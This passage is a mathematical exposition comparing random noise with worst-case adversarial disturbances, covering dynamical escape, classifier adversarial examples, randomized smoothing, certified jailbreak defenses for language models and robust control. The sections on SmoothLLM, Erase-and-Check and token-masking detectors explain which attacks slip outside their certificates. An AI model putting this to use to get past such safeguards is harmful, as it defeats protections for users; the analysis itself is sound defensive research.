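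Their main theorem covers a different kind of attack, a permanent change to the dynamics. Replacing $f$ with a rule that differs from it by less than the intensity at every state leaves an attractor near the old one. In the running example, adding 0.3 to $f$ only shifts the safe state to $-0.79$, while adding 0.4 removes it, and the system then ends up on the unsafe side from any starting point.

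Of two systems, one can have the higher quasipotential barrier and the other the higher intensity, so which is safer depends on the kind of disturbance expected. Suppose we stretch the running example so that the edge is three times as far away, and halve the restoring force. The barrier rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and at $\varepsilon = 0.025$ the system lasts more than 100,000 times as long under noise. It also withstands a single kick three times as large. But its intensity falls to 0.19, so a persistent push of 0.2 drives it out, while the original system would withstand that push forever.

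With more than one variable, the adversary can also gain by changing the direction of its push. In the damped Duffing oscillator, the restoring force on the way to the edge again reaches 0.385, but when Yu and Wang searched for the smallest peak push that causes an escape, they got 0.143. The best push changes direction in time with the body's own swinging, about once every 4.5 units of time, and so builds up the motion. With less friction, the threshold fell to 0.062.

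A system that is already swaying is also easier to push out. Yu and Wang added to the running example a slow background force, $0.3\cos(t/4)$, which averages to zero. The threshold intensity fell from 0.385 to 0.157, because a constant push now has to be strong enough only while the background force acts in the same direction. Replacing the background force with its average would overestimate the threshold by a factor of more than two.

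### Aim matters more than energy

Noise takes a long time to cause an escape, even though it constantly supplies energy and an action of 0.5 is enough. In a simulation of the running example with $\varepsilon = 0.025$ and time steps of 0.01, the noise uses an average action of $\varepsilon/2$ per step, or 1.25 per unit of time. It therefore uses the equivalent of the adversary's whole budget every 0.4 units. By the time the system first reaches the edge, the noise has typically used more than a billion times the action the adversary needs.

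Almost all of that energy goes into kicks that cancel each other. In 0.4 units of time, the kicks add up to a typical displacement of only 0.1, and the restoring force soon removes even that. Shorter time steps increase the energy of the noise without making the trajectory escape any sooner. The action of about 0.5 for a noise-driven escape is the action of the smooth path that the trajectory follows, without the jitter around it.

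A deliberate push can also fail if its timing is bad. A push of $10\sin(100t)$ peaks at 26 times the threshold intensity and has an action of 25 per unit of time, but it reverses so quickly that the state moves by at most about 0.2 and never comes near the edge. Exceeding the threshold is therefore necessary for an escape but not sufficient, because the disturbance must also push in the right direction for long enough. This is why a system may withstand large disturbances for years and then fail under a much smaller one designed by someone who has studied it.

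### Random kicks can miss the thinnest part of the basin

With a single kick, aim is a matter of direction. Klinshov, Nekorkin and Kurths (2015), in *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems*, define the stability threshold as the smallest distance between the attractor and the edge:

$$\sigma = \inf\{\,|a - b| : a \text{ in the attractor},\ b \text{ on the edge}\,\}.$$

No kick smaller than $\sigma$ can cause an escape from the attractor. A slightly larger kick can, if it points toward the nearest part of the edge. This threshold has been compared to the rating of a bulletproof vest, meaning the greatest bullet energy that the vest will certainly stop.

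Basin stability instead measures how the system copes with random kicks. It is the probability of return,

$$S_B = \int \chi(x)\,\rho(x)\,dx,$$

where $\rho$ is the probability density of the state just after a kick, and $\chi(x)$ is 1 if the system returns from $x$ and 0 otherwise. Researchers estimate it by simulating many random kicks and counting the returns. According to Mitra, Choudhary and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-node basin stability in complex dynamical networks*, Menck and colleagues introduced the measure in 2013. A recent survey by Morr, Kuehn and Datseris (2026), *Computing resilience measures in dynamical systems*, lists it separately from the stability threshold, which they call the minimal critical shock.

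$S_B$ depends on which kicks the researchers expect. In the running example, if every kick between $-2$ and $+2$ is equally likely, the system returns 75% of the time. If the kicks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25, it returns 99.997% of the time. The stability threshold is 1 in both cases because the basin is the same.

A basin can be large and still have an edge very close to the attractor. Krakovská and colleagues give an example shaped like a seven-petaled flower, whose edge is at distance $1 + \delta + \cos 7\varphi$ from the attractor in direction $\varphi$. With $\delta = 0.01$, the basin has the same area as a disk of radius 1.23, but between the petals its edge is only 0.01 from the attractor. A kick of 0.05 in a random direction causes an escape about 9% of the time, while an adversary who knows the shape succeeds every time with a kick barely above 0.01.

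Random kicks can mislead engineers about which direction is dangerous. Klinshov and colleagues studied a pendulum with friction under a constant turning force $P$, which power engineers use to model a generator. The pendulum can either hang still at an angle, representing a generator in step with the grid, or rotate without stopping, representing one that has fallen out of step. They calculated the stability threshold separately for kicks that raise the pendulum's velocity and kicks that lower it. The weakest kick that starts the rotation raises the velocity when $P$ is below about 0.15 and lowers it when $P$ is above that value.

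They then estimated basin stability by drawing random angles and random velocities of up to 3 in either direction. The system returned more often after negative kicks than after positive ones at every value of $P$. An engineer who relied on this result at a high $P$ would guard against positive kicks, although the weakest kick that can cause an escape is negative. Basin stability measures the share of random kicks that are harmless, but an adversary needs only the shortest way out, and the thin part of the basin around it has little volume. Klinshov and colleagues point out that in a system with many variables, a random kick slightly above the threshold is very unlikely to cause an escape, but a well-designed kick of the same size will.

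Mitra and colleagues extended basin stability to random kicks that hit several parts of a network at once, such as several generators in a power grid. They suggest using it to study targeted attacks by choosing which parts to hit. The kicks are still random, so the method describes an attacker who chooses the parts but not the direction of the kicks. An attacker who also chooses the direction may succeed with much smaller kicks.

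Finding the stability threshold requires a search. The algorithm of Klinshov and colleagues moves outward from the attractor until it crosses the edge, then follows the edge toward the nearby point closest to the attractor. It stops at a local minimum, so they restart it from many random places, but they still cannot be certain that no closer point exists. If the search finds a kick that causes an escape, the threshold is at most the size of that kick. Failing to find a smaller one does not rule one out, so engineers who want a guarantee need a separate argument that no smaller kick can work.

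### Noise that has a maximum size

Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so in principle it can cause an escape from any basin with an edge, if it acts in the right directions. Many real disturbances do have a maximum. For a system that is kicked at regular intervals, with no kick larger than a fixed size, Yu and Wang prove a theorem that connects random noise with the adversary's problem.

If the maximum kick size is below the threshold $\kappa(h)$, no sequence of kicks can cause an escape. The probability of escape is then exactly zero, whether or not the kicks are independent and whatever their distribution. If the maximum is above the threshold, at least one finite sequence of permitted kicks leads out of the basin, provided that the disturbed states remain bounded when the kicks are below the threshold. As the kicks become more frequent, the threshold per unit of time approaches the intensity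 of attraction. Engineers can therefore use the same threshold to assess an adversary with a given peak size and to determine when bounded noise cannot cause an escape.

The theorem does not give the probability of escape above the threshold. The noise might never produce the required sequence, for instance if all its kicks point away from the edge. Yu and Wang show that escape has a positive probability if the kicks are independent, every permitted size and direction can occur, and the escape sequence still works when the kicks differ slightly from it. They need more to guarantee that the system eventually escapes. It is enough that the next kick depends only on the current state and that, from every state the system can reach, the chance of escaping within the next $N$ kicks is at least some fixed $p > 0$. The average wait is then at most $N/p$ kicks.

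This wait can be very long. In their simulations of the mirrored running example, with ten kicks per unit of time and a maximum 20% above the threshold, the worst possible sequence pushed the system out in 66 kicks, or 6.6 units of time. When they instead drew the kicks uniformly from the same permitted range, none of 100,000 runs escaped within 200 units of time, and a separate numerical calculation put the probability of escape below one in a trillion. We can check this against the formula for Gaussian noise with the same variance as the uniform kicks, $\varepsilon = 0.007$, for which $e^{-V/\varepsilon}$ is about $10^{-31}$. The true figure is even lower because uniform kicks have no tails.

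Between these extremes, the escape probability depends strongly on how well the kicks line up. Yu and Wang also simulated noise that delivers the worst permitted kick 90% of the time and a uniform random kick otherwise. No runs escaped when the maximum kick was at or below the threshold. With a maximum 2.5% above the threshold, about 6 runs in 100,000 would escape within 200 units of time. The share rose to 8% when the maximum was 5% above the threshold, and to 99.9% when it was 10% above.

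## Why the gap between noise and search grows with dimension

In the running example, the state can move in only two directions, and half of all random kicks point toward the edge. When the state consists of thousands or billions of numbers, almost every direction runs nearly parallel to the closest part of the edge. Only a small part of a typical random kick then moves the state toward or away from the edge, while an adversary who knows the right direction can aim the whole kick at it.

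### A flat edge in many dimensions

Suppose the state has $d$ variables and the edge is flat, at distance $r$ from the attractor. An adversary pushes straight at the edge, so it needs a kick only slightly larger than $r$, whatever $d$ is.

A random kick spreads its size over all $d$ directions. The squares of its components add up to its squared length $L^2$, so the average square is $L^2/d$, and the component toward the edge has a typical size of $L/\sqrt d$. That component has to reach $r$, so random noise needs a size of about $r\sqrt d$, which in 10,000 dimensions is 100 times the size of the adversary's kick.

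At smaller sizes, a random kick almost never works. Suppose each component is Gaussian with standard deviation $s$, so that the kick has a typical size of $s\sqrt d$. It crosses the edge with probability $\Phi(-r/s)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is less than $z$. For noise of typical size $2r$, $s$ equals $2r/\sqrt d$, and the probability is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\sqrt d}{2}\right).$$

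The chance that random noise causes a departure from safe behavior is 31% in one dimension, about 3 in 10 million in 100 dimensions, and about $10^{-545}$ in 10,000. An adversary succeeds every time with a disturbance a little over half the noise's typical size.

The comparison keeps the total size of the noise fixed as $d$ grows. If each component keeps the same $s$ instead, the probability stays at $\Phi(-r/s)$ and only the total size grows. Adding 9,999 independent variables to the running example, each with its own noise, would not change the wait for an escape, although the noise would use 10,000 times as much action. So extra dimensions don't protect a system from noise of a given strength in each direction, but they make the total size of that noise a very misleading guide to what an adversary would need.

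The same gap appears when the limit is on how much each variable can change instead of on the total change. In *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin consider a system that compares a weighted sum of its $d$ inputs with a threshold. An adversary who can change each input by at most a small amount $e$ chooses the signs so that every change moves the sum in the same direction, and the total effect is proportional to $d\,e$. Changes with random signs mostly cancel, so their total effect grows only like $\sqrt d\,e$. The survey concludes that purely random stress tests are not enough.

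### Image classifiers

The $\sqrt d$ result comes from research on image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures. Only the geometry carries over, because a classifier has no dynamics that would undo a disturbance to the picture. The picture's pixel values correspond to the state, and the boundary between two labels corresponds to the edge.

By 2014, researchers had found that changes too faint to see could switch a classifier's label, while much larger random noise usually could not. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) explained this for linear classifiers, whose boundaries are flat. The paper defined robustness to noise as the largest noise size at which no more than a chosen fraction of random directions switch the label. For linear classifiers, this size is larger than the smallest change that can switch the label by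 a factor proportional to $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the input dimension.

They illustrate how inputs can sit so close to an accurate classifier's boundary with the task of telling pictures of a vertical line from pictures of a horizontal one. The vertical-line pictures are also very slightly brighter, so a linear classifier can sort them perfectly by total brightness without using the direction of the line. Faintly brightening or darkening every pixel together is then enough to reverse its answer, while random noise brightens some pixels and darkens others, so its effects on the total mostly cancel.

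Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied a case between noise and a free adversary. The adversary can search as much as it likes, but only among combinations of $m$ directions that someone else has drawn at random. The best push it can make points along the projection of the ideal direction onto those $m$ dimensions. A random $m$-dimensional subspace contains about $m/d$ of the squared length of any given direction, so the adversary needs a push of about

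$$r\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}.$$

With $m = d$ this is $r$, the size a free adversary needs, and with $m = 1$ it is $r\sqrt d$, the size random noise needs. Even very little freedom to search removes most of the protection. For a picture with 150,000 values, random noise needs a size of about $390r$, but an adversary restricted to 1% of the dimensions needs only $10r$.

Fawzi and his coauthors tested this on four image networks, with $m$ as small as a hundredth of $d$. On average, the smallest push that changed the label was within 10% of the prediction. They also tried restricting the adversary to combinations of a few words, such as "SPAIN", placed at random positions and sizes in the picture. The formula predicts that this adversary needs a push 15 times as large as an unrestricted one does. The push they found changed the label, although the altered picture looked the same as the original.

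At the purely random end, the theory fits less well. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, prove that a kick drawn evenly from a ball of radius $a$ crosses a flat edge with probability of at most

$$\frac12\left(1 - \frac{r^2}{a^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

They also trained networks to tell two types of object apart in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 3,072 values each. In the median task, their attack switched the label of 90% of the test pictures. They then added random noise to each of these vulnerable pictures 2,000 separate times and counted how many pictures changed label at least once.

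| Largest random kick, compared with the attack | Vulnerable test pictures that any of 2,000 kicks switched |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.17% |
| 5 times | 2.6% |
| 10 times | 41% |

Even random kicks of up to five times the attack's size rarely worked, which shows the gap clearly. But kicks of up to ten times the size should have succeeded on at most about one picture in 5,000 if the edges were flat and the attacks were the smallest possible. For two larger networks, whose pictures had 150,528 values, such kicks worked on 1.4% and 2.5% of the vulnerable pictures, though the formula predicts essentially none. Either the attack, which searched along a single direction for each picture, often missed the shortest way out, or the edges bend toward the pictures. The $\sqrt d$ formula is therefore unsafe for estimating an accident rate, even where it correctly predicts that noise will do much less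 harm than an adversary.

Sutton and coauthors also added random noise to the pictures during training. Even large noise did not significantly reduce the networks' vulnerability to attack, and it greatly reduced their accuracy.

### When the edge bends

A curved edge can close the gap or widen it. Suppose the basin is a ball of radius $R$, and the attractor lies inside it at distance $r$ from the surface. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the shortest way out. By Pythagoras, a kick in that direction leaves the ball at a distance of about

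$$\sqrt{R^2 - (R-r)^2} = \sqrt{2Rr - r^2}.$$

With $R = 50r$, this is about $10r$, whether in ten thousand dimensions or ten billion. The gap grows like $\sqrt d$ only until $d$ is comparable to $2R/r$. If the attractor is at the center of the ball, there is no gap, because the boundary is equally far in every direction.

If the edge bends the other way, the gap can be even larger than for a flat edge. Suppose that only a ball of radius $50r$ is unsafe, and that its nearest point is at distance $r$. In 10,000 dimensions, a kick of any strength in a random direction has a probability of less than $10^{-80}$ of hitting this ball, while an adversary still needs a kick of only size $r$ to reach it.

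The 2016 theorem requires the boundary to be nearly flat, with a radius of curvature more than $5d/m$ times the distance $r$. From two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of real networks, Fawzi and colleagues estimated that this condition holds when $m$ is about a thousandth of $d$, which requires a radius of at least $5{,}000r$. For pure noise, where $m = 1$, the condition requires a radius of at least $750{,}000r$ on a picture with 150,000 values. Their estimate does not establish that the boundary is that flat, so it is consistent with the departures that Sutton and coauthors measured.

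Noise tests detect a weakness when the edge is close enough. If $r$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$ as the dimension grows, noise of a fixed size crosses the edge with a constant probability, so a modest number of trials will reveal the weakness. Sutton and colleagues point out that a somewhat larger margin is more deceptive, because it makes random failures extremely rare but is still narrow enough for an adversary to cross easily.

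### Why sampling cannot find the threshold

The stability threshold $\sigma$ is the size of the smallest kick that causes an escape. Klinshov and colleagues worked out why engineers can't measure it in a system with many variables by trying random kicks of size $q$ and lowering $q$ until none of them causes an escape.

All kicks of size $q$ from the attractor end on a sphere. If $q$ is slightly above $\sigma$, only a small cap of the sphere sticks out through the edge. Near the place where a sphere of radius $\sigma$ would just touch the edge, both surfaces are approximately parabolic, so they separate in proportion to the square of the sideways distance $y$. The cap ends where

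$$q - \sigma \approx c\,y^2,$$

with a constant $c$ that depends on how sharply the two surfaces curve. Its width is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{q-\sigma}$. With $N$ variables, the surface of the sphere has $N-1$ dimensions, and the area of the cap is proportional to its width to the power $N-1$. The share of random kicks that cause an escape then follows the law

$$1 - S_B \sim (q-\sigma)^{(N-1)/2},$$

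where $S_B$ is the basin stability, the share of kicks after which the system returns. The derivation assumes that the edge is smooth and curves differently from the sphere at the point of contact.

Halving the excess $q-\sigma$ halves the chance of an escape when there are three variables, and divides it by $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, when there are 101. With 101 variables and a flat edge, a random kick 1% above the threshold has a probability of less than $10^{-86}$ of causing an escape.

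Klinshov and his coauthors saw the effect in simulated networks of up to 100 connected units. They applied random kicks of one fixed size and gradually strengthened the connections, which raised the stability threshold. Plotted on a linear scale, basin stability seemed to reach 100% well before the threshold exceeded the kick size. The few remaining escapes were visible only on a logarithmic scale, and they followed the scaling law. An engineer who read the threshold off the linear plot would have wrongly concluded that kicks of this size could not disrupt the network.

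Engineers can use the same law to check whether a directed search has found the closest exit. Suppose the search found an exit at distance $\sigma_1$. If a closer exit exists, its cap on a sphere slightly larger than $\sigma_1$ is usually far bigger than the known exit's cap, so nearly every random kick of that size that escapes will do so through the closer exit. If a new search started from such a kick leads back to the known exit, that is strong evidence against a closer one. However, this check requires a random kick that escapes, and in many dimensions engineers may never see one. The check can also miss a closer exit that is so narrow that its cap is small.

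### What a passed noise test guarantees

Suppose a system returns after each of a million random Gaussian kicks. Engineers can then be 95% confident that the chance of an escape is at most 3 in a million. If they also know that the edge is flat, then $\Phi(-r/s)$ is at most 3 in a million, so $r$ is at least $4.5s$. In 10,000 dimensions, a typical kick has size $100s$. The test therefore rules out escape only for chosen pushes smaller than about a twentieth of a typical random kick.

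If the shape of the edge is unknown, the test does not establish even that much, because random kicks can miss a thin spike of unsafe states that reaches almost to the attractor.

Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by changing the system. Every time the system runs, it adds fresh Gaussian noise to its own state. Let $g(x)$ be the probability that it behaves safely when the noise is centered on $x$, and suppose that $g(x) = p$. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published a guarantee for image classifiers which, in these terms, states that for every push $w$,

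$$g(x+w) \ge \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{|w|}{s}\right).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$.

To prove this, we find the system with score $p$ that a given push would harm most. The push moves the center of the noise, which makes some noisy states more likely and others less likely. For Gaussian noise, the ratio between the new and old probabilities depends only on how far a state lies in the direction of the push. The worst system therefore fails at every state beyond a flat plane perpendicular to the push. For the score to be $p$, this plane must lie at distance $s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$. The push moves the center of the noise $|w|$ closer to the plane, which gives the formula. Because a flat edge is the worst case for a smoothed system, engineers no longer need to know the edge's true shape.

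The guarantee depends on adding the noise when the system is in use. If engineers add it only during testing, an adversary can push the state exactly into the thin spike, where it stays. With fresh noise at every use, the state almost always lands outside the spike. The guarantee also requires the adversary to choose the push before the system draws the noise, because an adversary who knew the noise could cancel it.

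The smoothed score stays above one half as long as $|w|$ is less than $s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. This limit is $1.28s$ for a score of 90%, $2.33s$ for 99%, and $4.5s$ for a failure rate of 3 in a million. It does not depend on $d$, but the typical size of the noise, $s\sqrt d$, grows with $d$. To certify a push as large as the noise, engineers would have to show that the failure rate is below $\Phi(-\sqrt d)$, and the number of trials needed grows roughly like $e^{d/2}$. They can certify larger pushes by using stronger noise, but only if the system still works under it.

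Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, applied the theorem to a language model's weights. Their example is Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with about 7.6 billion weights. From tests with random weight changes, they estimated that the model keeps a safety score of at least 0.9 when every weight receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.003. The smoothed score then stays above one half for any total change of up to

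$$0.003 \times 1.28 \approx 0.004.$$

The noise has a typical size of $0.003 \times \sqrt{7.6 \times 10^9}$, or about 260, so the model keeps most of its safety under random changes 68,000 times as large as the largest adversarial change the guarantee covers.

A change of 0.004 to a single weight reaches the limit. Fine-tuning that changes every weight by only one ten-millionth exceeds it, because those changes add up to a distance of 0.009. Better test results would help little, since even a failure rate of 3 in a million would extend the limit only to 0.014. The paper describes the result as a loose guarantee against any fine-tuning, including harmful fine-tuning. That is mathematically correct, but the guarantee covers too small a distance to be useful in practice at this noise level. The model may still be safe beyond 0.004, because the theorem gives only a lower bound on the score.

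The guarantee also assumes that whoever changes the weights cannot turn off the noise. A company that fine-tunes a model for a customer and runs it on its own servers could ensure this, but someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without noise.

### Certified defenses for prompts

Text is made of discrete characters and tokens (the word pieces a language model reads), so a defense cannot add a little Gaussian noise to it. Instead, researchers make many copies of a prompt, randomly change or hide parts of each, and combine the results. A certificate for such a defense usually covers only attacks that change up to a certain number of characters or tokens.

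SmoothLLM, an early example, changes random characters in each copy and takes a majority vote over the model's responses. As *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out formally, its certificate assumes that the adversary has added a suffix that stops working once at least $k$ of its characters change. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a random copy changes that many. The number of safe copies out of $n$ then follows a binomial distribution, so at least half are safe with probability

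$$\sum_{t \ge n/2} \binom{n}{t}\,\alpha^t (1-\alpha)^{n-t}.$$

With ten copies and $\alpha = 0.8$, the defense holds 99.4% of the time.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that the assumption about the suffix rarely holds in practice. In tests with two kinds of attack, the success rate fell exponentially as more characters changed but did not drop abruptly to zero. The paper therefore assumes only that a changed suffix fails with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 in our example, the chance that a copy is safe falls to 0.64, and the defense fails 11% of the time instead of 0.6%. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) offers a general analysis for comparing smoothing defenses.

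Even a more realistic $\varepsilon$ does not help against a different kind of attack. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) notes that SmoothLLM's certificate holds only if the hostile text is a fragile suffix, and that the certificate of another defense, Erase-and-Check, holds only if the text is an unbroken block of limited length at the end of the prompt. Against other attacks the certificate does not apply, and the defense may be no safer than the model alone.

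Certificates that allow changes anywhere in the prompt exist, but they cover very few changes. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, certify a detector, a model with instructions to flag harmful prompts. One version hides each token with probability $\beta$. If an adversary changes $k$ tokens, a copy hides all of them with probability $\beta^k$, and it is then indistinguishable from a copy of the original prompt. In the worst case, the detector misses the altered prompt in every other copy. If it flags a share $p$ of the copies of the original, it is certain to flag only a share

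$$p - (1 - \beta^k)$$

of the copies of the altered prompt. With $\beta = 0.1$ and two changed tokens, even a perfect $p$ guarantees no more than 1%.

To get a useful number, the researchers set a very low alarm threshold. The system treats a prompt as harmful if the detector flags more than 0.0046% of the copies, or about one in 22,000. The formula then allows at most four changed tokens at $\beta = 0.1$. On 50 harmful prompts, a detector built on OpenAI's GPT-4o reached an average of 2.00 tokens with hiding and 2.02 with random replacement. In six representative cases, raising the threshold to 10% reduced the average to zero, because even one changed token can bring the guaranteed share down to 10%.

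The researchers used a million noisy copies of each prompt to compute these certificates. A defender would also need tens of thousands of copies per prompt to apply such a low threshold reliably. The researchers set the threshold using ordinary prompts but did not independently measure how often it would cause false alarms in general use.

In a second setting, the defender leaves the first ten tokens alone and adds noise to the rest of the prompt and to a stretch of padding after it. With $\beta = 0.25$, the certificate for a detector built on Llama-3-8B covered an average of 6.41 replaced tokens. It applies only to replacements within the noised region, not to a suffix of arbitrary length. Both certificates concern only the detector's decision. Chen and colleagues describe how to certify the safety of a model's response in the same way, but they expect this to be difficult in practice.

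The newer *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger number that its proof does not support. Its defense shows a model random selections of a prompt's tokens and takes a majority vote of the results. The paper assumes that an adversary cannot change the system prompt or the chat template. With 70% of the tokens visible in each selection, it reports certificates that cover an average of 14.6 changed tokens. But a single changed token is visible in 70% of the selections, and in the worst case it flips the result in all of them, which is enough to change the majority vote.

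The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Let $\rho$ be the probability that a copy shows none of the changed tokens. The proof correctly requires the winning share of the vote to exceed the other by more than $2(1-\rho)$, but the theorem states this margin as $1-2\rho$. With one changed token, $\rho$ is 0.3, and the required margin is an impossible 140%. The correct condition can hold only if $\rho$ is above one half. Showing 10% of the tokens would allow for at most six changes. At that setting, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing would score about 25%, was 34%, compared with 68% when 70% of the tokens were shown.

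In the same experiments, the defense reduced the success rate of one known attack from 84.2% to 1.2%. This measurement does not depend on the faulty theorem, but it is evidence only about that attack, not the worst case.

Counting changed tokens is also a poor measure of how much a prompt has changed. Chen and his coauthors judged that changing about three well-chosen tokens, on average, could remove the harmful meaning from one of their 50 prompts. A detector guaranteed to keep flagging a prompt after more changes than that would flag some harmless prompts. Yet someone can also reword a harmful request so that it keeps its meaning but hardly any of its original tokens, which puts it far outside the certified distance.

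## Robust control: bounding the worst case instead of estimating a rate

Robust control is a branch of control theory for designing systems that withstand every disturbance up to a given size, without assigning probabilities to them. Tedrake (2024), in *Algorithms for Walking, Running, Swimming, Flying, and Manipulation*, gives the example of a drone that will not crash as long as wind gusts stay below 35 miles per hour. Engineers can make this claim without knowing how often each kind of gust occurs, but they have to show that no pattern of gusts below the limit would cause a crash, including patterns nobody has tried.

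The smoothing certificates for language models achieve something similar by adding noise to the system, whereas robust control works from a mathematical model of the dynamics. Dupuis, James and Petersen (2000), in *Robust Properties of Risk–Sensitive Control*, explain that the field grew out of distrust of such models, which nearly always omit some of the dynamics and only approximate the true probability distributions.

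### The H-infinity criterion

Engineers first choose an output $z$, a list of the quantities they want to keep small, such as the distance from the safe state and the effort the controller spends. The energy of a signal is the time integral of its square, so the energy of a disturbance is twice its action. A system that starts at rest in its safe state satisfies the H-infinity criterion at level $\gamma$ if

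$$\int_0^T |z|^2\,dt \;\le\; \gamma^2 \int_0^T |w|^2\,dt$$

for every disturbance $w$ of finite energy and every time $T$. The smallest $\gamma$ that works is the system's gain. H-infinity control looks for the controller with the smallest gain.

A single variable with $dx/dt = -cx + w$ and output $z = x$ gives a simple example. An adversary can push the state to $1$ and hold it there with a constant push of $c$. Each further unit of time adds $1$ to the output energy and $c^2$ to the disturbance energy, so the ratio of output to disturbance energy approaches $1/c^2$. No disturbance achieves a higher ratio, so the gain, which is the square root of this bound, is $1/c$. The worst disturbance by this measure just cancels the restoring force, whereas the least-action escape path requires a push twice as strong as that force.

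In a system with two attractors, no finite $\gamma$ works for all disturbances. In the running example, a push with an action slightly above 0.5 moves the state to the unsafe side, where it stays. The output energy then grows without bound, although the disturbance had finite energy. For such a system, the bound can hold only for disturbances below some budget, which engineers have to find.

### From an energy budget to a guarantee

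Nobody can check infinitely many disturbances one at a time. Engineers instead look for a storage function $M(x)$, which is zero at the safe state, never negative, and satisfies the dissipation inequality

$$\frac{dM}{dt} \le \gamma^2|w|^2 - |z|^2$$

at every state and for every push. $M$ works like a bank account. The disturbance energy is the deposit, at a rate of $\gamma^2$, and the output energy is the withdrawal. Since the account starts empty and never goes negative, total withdrawals cannot exceed total deposits, which is the H-infinity criterion. For the single variable above, $M = x^2/c$ works with $\gamma = 1/c$, because the right side exceeds the left by $(w/c - x)^2$, which is never negative.

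A similar argument shows that a system stays inside its basin. Suppose that $dM/dt \le |w|^2$ for every disturbance $w$. Then $M$ never exceeds the total disturbance energy so far. If an adversary's total energy is at most $R^2$, the state stays in the region where $M \le R^2$. If that region lies inside the basin, the adversary can't force an escape.

In the running example we can use $M = (x^2-1)^2$. A short calculation gives

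$$|w|^2 - \frac{dM}{dt} = \bigl(w - 2x(x^2-1)\bigr)^2 \ge 0.$$

At the edge, $M$ equals 1, so no disturbance with energy below 1, or action below 0.5, can push the state there. This proves the value of the barrier $V$ without comparing escape paths. The expression in the large brackets is zero only when the push is twice the restoring force, so any other push uses more energy than necessary. Smaller limits on the disturbance confine the state to a narrower range. With an action of at most 0.32, the adversary can only move the state between $-1.34$ and $-0.45$.

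This $M$ is twice the quasipotential, which engineers seldom know for a complicated system, but they can guess a simpler function and check whether it satisfies the inequality. For example, $M = 1.08\,(x+1)^2$ satisfies it within 0.61 of the safe state, so an escape needs an action of at least 0.20. This bound is valid, though well below the true value of 0.5. Searching for escapes gives an upper bound. The constant-speed crossing, for instance, has an action of 0.53, so $V$ can't be higher than that. Together, these results place the barrier between 0.20 and 0.53, and engineers can narrow the range by improving either bound.

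Computers can also search for storage functions. *Reachability Analysis Using Dissipation Inequalities For Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2018) describes a method for systems with polynomial dynamics. It allows for disturbances of limited energy, uncertain parameters and some unmodeled dynamics together, and the examples include nonlinear aircraft models. *Finite Horizon Backward Reachability Analysis and Control Synthesis for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2018) adds a limit on how fast the adversary can use its energy. The search may fail even when the system is safe. *Using SOS and Sublevel Set Volume Minimization* (2019) notes that no known theorem guarantees that a suitable polynomial exists.

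### A game between controller and adversary

So far the dynamics were fixed. When engineers can also choose a control input $u$, they can treat the design as a game. The controller tries to minimize, and an adversary tries to maximize,

$$\int \left(|z|^2 - \gamma^2|w|^2\right) dt.$$

The adversary's objective increases with the size of the output and decreases with the energy the adversary uses. Tedrake describes the adversary as omniscient because it knows the state and can choose any push at any moment.

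Let $M(x)$ now be the value of the game, which is the total that the adversary can secure from state $x$ when both sides play as well as possible. If the dynamics are $dx/dt = f(x,u) + w$, this value satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation

$$0 = \min_u \max_w \left[\,|z|^2 - \gamma^2|w|^2 + \nabla M \cdot \bigl(f(x,u) + w\bigr)\right].$$

The first two terms in the bracket are what the adversary gains now, and the last is the change in what it can still gain. Under best play the bracket is zero at every state. The best push is $w = \nabla M/(2\gamma^2)$, which points in the direction where the adversary's future gains rise fastest. Any other push makes the bracket negative, so $M$ satisfies the dissipation inequality and serves as the storage function for the controller that solves the game.

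A small example shows what a lower gain costs. Let $dx/dt = u + w$, so that the controller supplies all of the restoring force, and let the output energy be the integral of $x^2 + u^2$. Solving the equation gives $u = -kx$ with

$$k = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - 1/\gamma^2}}.$$

When $\gamma$ is infinite, the equation is the one for ordinary optimal control (*Optimal $H_{\infty}$ control based on stable manifold of discounted Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation*, 2024), and $k$ is 1, which minimizes the average cost under random noise. With $k = 1$, the worst ratio of output energy to disturbance energy is 2. Raising $k$ to $5/3$ lowers the worst ratio to 1.36 and raises the average cost by 13%. Raising it to 5 lowers the ratio to 1.04 but makes the average cost 2.6 times the minimum. No $k$ lowers the ratio to 1, and the equation has no solution for $\gamma$ of 1 or less.

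For linear systems with quadratic costs, the equation reduces to a matrix equation that computers solve easily. Engineers lower $\gamma$ step by step until the matrix equation no longer has a solution. For nonlinear systems, *State-dependent Riccati equation feedback stabilization for nonlinear PDEs* (2021) describes finding the smallest $\gamma$ as a challenging problem in its own right.

### Dividing a fixed restoring strength

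Robust control can lead to a different design from one based on noise. Suppose a system has two variables,

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -c_1x_1 + w_1, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = -c_2x_2 + w_2,$$

and escapes when either one reaches a distance of 1 from the safe state at zero. Engineers can divide a total restoring strength of 11 between $c_1$ and $c_2$. The noise has level 1 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second, where the level is the factor that multiplies the Brownian motion.

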